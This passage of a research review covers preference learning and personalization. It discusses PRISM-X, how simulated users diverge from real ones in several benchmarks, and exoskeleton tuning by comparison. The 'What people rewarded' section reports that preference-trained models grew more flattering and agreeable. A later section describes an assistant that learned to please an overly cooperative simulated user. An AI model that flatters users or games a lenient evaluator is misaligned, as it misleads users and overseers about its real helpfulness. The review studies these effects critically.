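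| Model | Share of first replies chosen as favourite | Rating compared with the generic model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on people's choices clearly helped, but about three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from the pooled data. Tailoring the model to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100. That difference was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the final rankings.

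One possible reason is that people agree a lot about what makes a reply good. Another is that the system had little to learn from, since half the people in PRISM had six conversations or fewer. Kirk and colleagues suggest a third reason, which is that if people returned to subjects they had discussed two years earlier, the pooled model may already have learned how people interested in those subjects like to be answered.

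Short replies partly explain why the prompted model did badly. Its replies averaged 262 characters at the start of a conversation, against 306 for the generic model and about 355 for the two trained on PRISM. The odds that a person would choose a reply rose by 57% with every extra 100 characters. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely than the generic one to be people's favourite. The pooled model's advantage shrank a lot, but the individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one. The models were also small and their prompts simple, and Kirk and colleagues expect written profiles to work better in leading models.

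PRISM-X is strong evidence about learning from answers, but it doesn't test asking, because none of the models chose a question. They learned from scores people had given to replies on subjects the people themselves had brought up.

#### How far the participants agreed with themselves

Kirk and colleagues estimated a ceiling on prediction accuracy by checking how often a person's ratings and rankings in the same round put the same model on top. The two matched 68.8% of the time. As with repeated answers, a perfect predictor might do somewhat better than that. But people gave both judgements in one sitting, so the judgements may have matched more often than they would have a week apart.

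People's explicit judgements agreed much less with their behaviour. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each person wrote to first after seeing the opening replies, and how much they wrote to each one. These measures identified the same favourite as the explicit judgements only about 30–39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance. This doesn't show that people misjudged the models, because someone may write more to a model that keeps misunderstanding them, and the participants had instructions to try all four.

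Participants also saw the description of ideal AI behaviour that they had written in 2023. 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, even though the share of the group using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. High agreement is easy to get with this question, because people in the choice blindness experiments readily endorsed what they believed to be their own earlier choices. When participants could edit the description, 47% did, though usually only slightly.

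The returning participants were fairly positive about systems that ask. On a 100-point acceptability scale, they gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on explicit answers or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history.

#### What people rewarded

Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the replies for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Replies from the models trained on PRISM were more specific than the others (by 0.46 points), but also more flattering and agreeable (by 0.50) and more like those of a friend (by 0.63). People rated replies higher when they had more of any of these traits, even after adjusting for length.

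| Trait | Increase after training on PRISM | Rating points for each extra point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery and agreement | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Seeking a relationship | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of how much each trait contributed to the higher ratings. The estimate is valid only if the traits caused the ratings, which the experiment didn't establish. If they did, most of the contribution came from more specific answers, but flattery and friendliness together contributed nearly as much.

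Held-out choices can't reveal this problem, because a model that flatters people will score well on them for as long as people enjoy flattery. A fair test would also measure later whether people were glad they had used the system. Kirk and colleagues didn't follow their participants beyond the session, so they can't say whether the flattery did any harm.

### Why simulated users mislead

Bringing back 530 people is slow and expensive, so most researchers use simulated users instead. Kirk and colleagues tested this approach by having GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play each participant in the same experiment. The model received the participant's demographic details, stated values and description of ideal AI behaviour.

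| Source of the favourite | Agreement with the person's own ranking |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Twin that held its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Twin that read the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

The order in which the models were listed strongly affected the twins' rankings. Twins that held their own conversations ranked the first model best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four screen positions best between 23% and 29% of the time. The twins also chose safe subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

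Simulated users can change how the tested model behaves. With real people, flattery from one side tended to increase flattery from the other. The simulated twins were much more flattering than people, but when a twin's flattery increased, the model's next reply became slightly less flattering. A researcher who used only the twins could therefore miss how flattery builds up in real conversations.

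#### An easier customer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model normally plays the customer, who might want to change a flight or return a purchase. In this study, people also played the customer, with the same instructions and the same agent.

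Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator's resemblance to people from 0 to 100 by averaging six measures. Four compare habits of conversation, such as politeness or how much information each message contains. The others compare how often the agent succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards. For a habit that appears in *M*% of the simulator's messages and *H*% of people's, the similarity is

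similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 48. Only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7.

The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. Simulators tended to give all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they politely tried something else, while some people complained that it was ridiculous.

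The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on as many as 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate people, probably because those models had trouble following the instructions for their role. Describing these differences in one simulator's prompt, to try to make it more realistic, lowered its overall score from 70.9 to 64.6.

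The automatic measure of success was unreliable too. τ-bench checks whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People considered the outcome successful in 71% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed.

The participants in this study were role-playing, so real customers, with their own money at stake, may differ from the simulators even more than they did.

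#### Training with the wrong user

Simulated users can also affect what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One version of the simulated user was a language model instructed to act like a person, and another was the same model after training on real people's messages to chatbots.

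Then 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn.

| Simulated user in training | Assistant's score with that simulated user, before and after training | Share of people's choices won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told to act like a person | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Language model trained on real messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

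Both assistants improved by 20 points or more in simulation, but people noticed only the second one's improvement. The first had apparently learned to please a simulated user who was more cooperative than real people are. Using a more capable model to play the user didn't help significantly, but using a larger model trained on real messages did, at least on an automatic test based on real conversations.

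This makes the results for STaR-GATE and TO-GATE harder to interpret, because their developers trained and tested them only with language models playing the user. Training on simulated users can work, though. Pranav M R and colleagues' image assistant learned to ask questions this way and helped 76 real people. But its simulated user only had to report details of a photograph, which may be easier to imitate than working out what to write.

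#### What simulated users are still good for

Simulated users can still show which of several systems is better if the difference is large. In the PRISM-X experiment, the four models' overall strength according to the twins correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with their strength according to people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for fast, broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check the conclusions.

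That seems sensible, but four models are a small sample for a correlation, and most of the agreement comes from the large gap between the models trained on PRISM and the other two. The twins that read people's conversations put the pooled model ahead of the individual one, while real people did the opposite. Those two models differ only in whether they adapt to the user. Simulated users may therefore be least reliable for testing whether adaptation helps, which is the comparison that matters most in preference elicitation. The effects there are small and vary from person to person.

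### When people don't explain what is wrong

In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how much correction an assistant gets from the user when it guesses wrong. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent receives a short request and incomplete records, while the user knows several facts that the records lack, for example that a driver has to be back by 10:00. Most of these facts are about the situation rather than the user's preferences, but in either case the agent has to find out what matters to its decision.

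Because these are mathematical planning problems, a program can calculate how much each fact matters. It gives every plan a loss, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out. The value of knowing a fact is then a form of minimax regret:

value of the fact = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Asking a question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In one task, a sweet factory faces new prices for maltose and glucose syrup. Both reduce its profit, but once the agent knows everything else, only the maltose price changes the best recipe, so asking about glucose syrup would not improve the plan. Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with ones like the glucose syrup price, which sound just as relevant but don't change the best plan.

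Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could ask questions, propose a plan and revise it up to twice. Tang and colleagues also ran the same tasks with an ordinary simulated user.

| | Real people | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| First plan impossible to carry out | 32.9% | 48.5% |
| Final plan impossible to carry out | 7.6% | 6.1% |
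| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% |

When people saw a wrong plan, they often said only that it was wrong. The simulated user nearly always supplied the missing fact, so the agent could fix its plan without asking a good question. But the agent's first plans failed more often with the simulated user than with people, so the simulated user wasn't more helpful at every stage.

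Tang and colleagues used the recorded sessions to build a more realistic simulator, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. They tested four models with it on all 43 tasks. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, began with an impossible plan on 58% of the tasks, and the worst did so on 98%. When the models had all the facts from the start, they did so on 5–28% of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

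One model hardly asked anything. The other three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and 32–41% of the similar-looking facts that didn't. On a set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more questions, about 11 per task, but still learned just 37% of the important facts, along with 39% of the similar-looking ones. Models had to work out for themselves what was missing, unlike in the earlier tests, where they were told and nearly always recognised when to ask.

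These tasks were harder than real conversations because the user could answer only questions about a specific person, vehicle or other item. A real dispatcher who was asked "Any other constraints?" would probably mention the driver who has to be back by 10:00, but the participants could give no useful reply. They were also reading facts from notes. An expert would know the facts and might volunteer more of them, or might leave some out, assuming that everybody already knew them.

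When a user rejects a flight, a travel assistant should ask why, because "not that one" could be an objection to the fare, the layover or the airline.

### Tuning an exoskeleton by comparison

Some of the best results with real people come from physical devices. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears to support or move their limbs, and its designers can't easily calculate which way of walking will feel comfortable. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) had three people walk in an exoskeleton with different step lengths. After each walk, the wearer said whether it was better or worse than the previous one, and could ask for longer or shorter steps. The system then updated a Gaussian process model of the wearer's preferences and chose the next step length to try.

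After 20 walks, each person tried three step lengths in random order: the one the model rated best, one in the middle and the one it rated worst. All three people ranked them as the model predicted, without knowing which was which. Random rankings would have a 1 in 216 chance of matching the predictions for all three people.

About six months later, Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, extended the method to six settings, including step width and the tilt of the pelvis. With ten values for each setting there would be a million combinations, too many to update after every answer. The new system therefore works along one line at a time:

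1. It draws a line in a random direction through the combination that currently looks best.
2. It updates its estimates only for points on that line and for combinations the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. It draws one possible utility function from its current beliefs and tries the combination that this function ranks highest. This method, called Thompson sampling, favours promising combinations but still tries some uncertain ones.
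4. The wearer compares the result with the previous walk and can suggest a change.

Six able-bodied people each did 30 trials, which took about an hour. They then compared the predicted best walk with four random ones, without knowing that the test had begun. Four people preferred the predicted walk every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one preferred it only once. In total, they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, which guessing would match less than once in a thousand tries.

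However, a random walk is a weak comparison. A fairer one would be a sensible standard setting, which is what the user would get if the system didn't ask. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* describes one person who compared settings of an artificial ankle until the system arrived at an optimum. In the final test, that person preferred the starting setting. One case doesn't show how common this is, but a test against random settings couldn't have detected that the person preferred the original.

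Wearers can also do the tuning themselves. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a remote control for four timings of a hip exoskeleton. Participants took about 11 minutes on average to find a setting they liked, spending around 19 seconds on each one they tried. Walking with that setting took 16.6% less energy than walking in the device with its assistance off. But moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride didn't significantly change the energy saved. The study also didn't compare people's own settings with a shared one, so it can't show how much the personal tuning contributed.

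Preferences for these devices depend on the situation too. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, studied nine people using ankle and elbow exoskeletons at different walking speeds and loads. Their preferences tended to be more alike in similar conditions, so a system could reuse some answers from one speed at a similar speed. With only five trials per condition, reusing answers raised the correlation between the system's estimates and estimates based on all the data from 0.64 to 0.72 for the ankle, and from 0.48 to 0.53 for the elbow. It also improved predictions of held-out answers. These results come from reanalysing recorded answers, and nobody has yet worn a device that learns this way.

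#### Why this case is easier

Exoskeletons avoid several difficulties that a travel assistant faces. The system has only one to six settings to learn, and the designers know what they are, so the model is less likely to omit an important concern. Similar settings usually feel similar, so each answer informs the estimates for many others.

The wearer also experiences each option before judging it. They don't have to imagine how a longer step would feel or put a price on it, so hypothetical bias is unlikely. If they are unsure, they can walk again. A traveller can't try two layovers before choosing one, and often has to judge a flight from a few numbers on a screen.

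Relying on direct experience also has drawbacks. Every question takes physical effort, and the participants in the 2019 study had trouble remembering more than two walks at once, so they compared each walk only with the one before. An hour of testing also can't show what a person will find comfortable after months of use. The people who most need such a device may have different preferences from these participants, and Tucker and colleagues planned to test people with paraplegia next.
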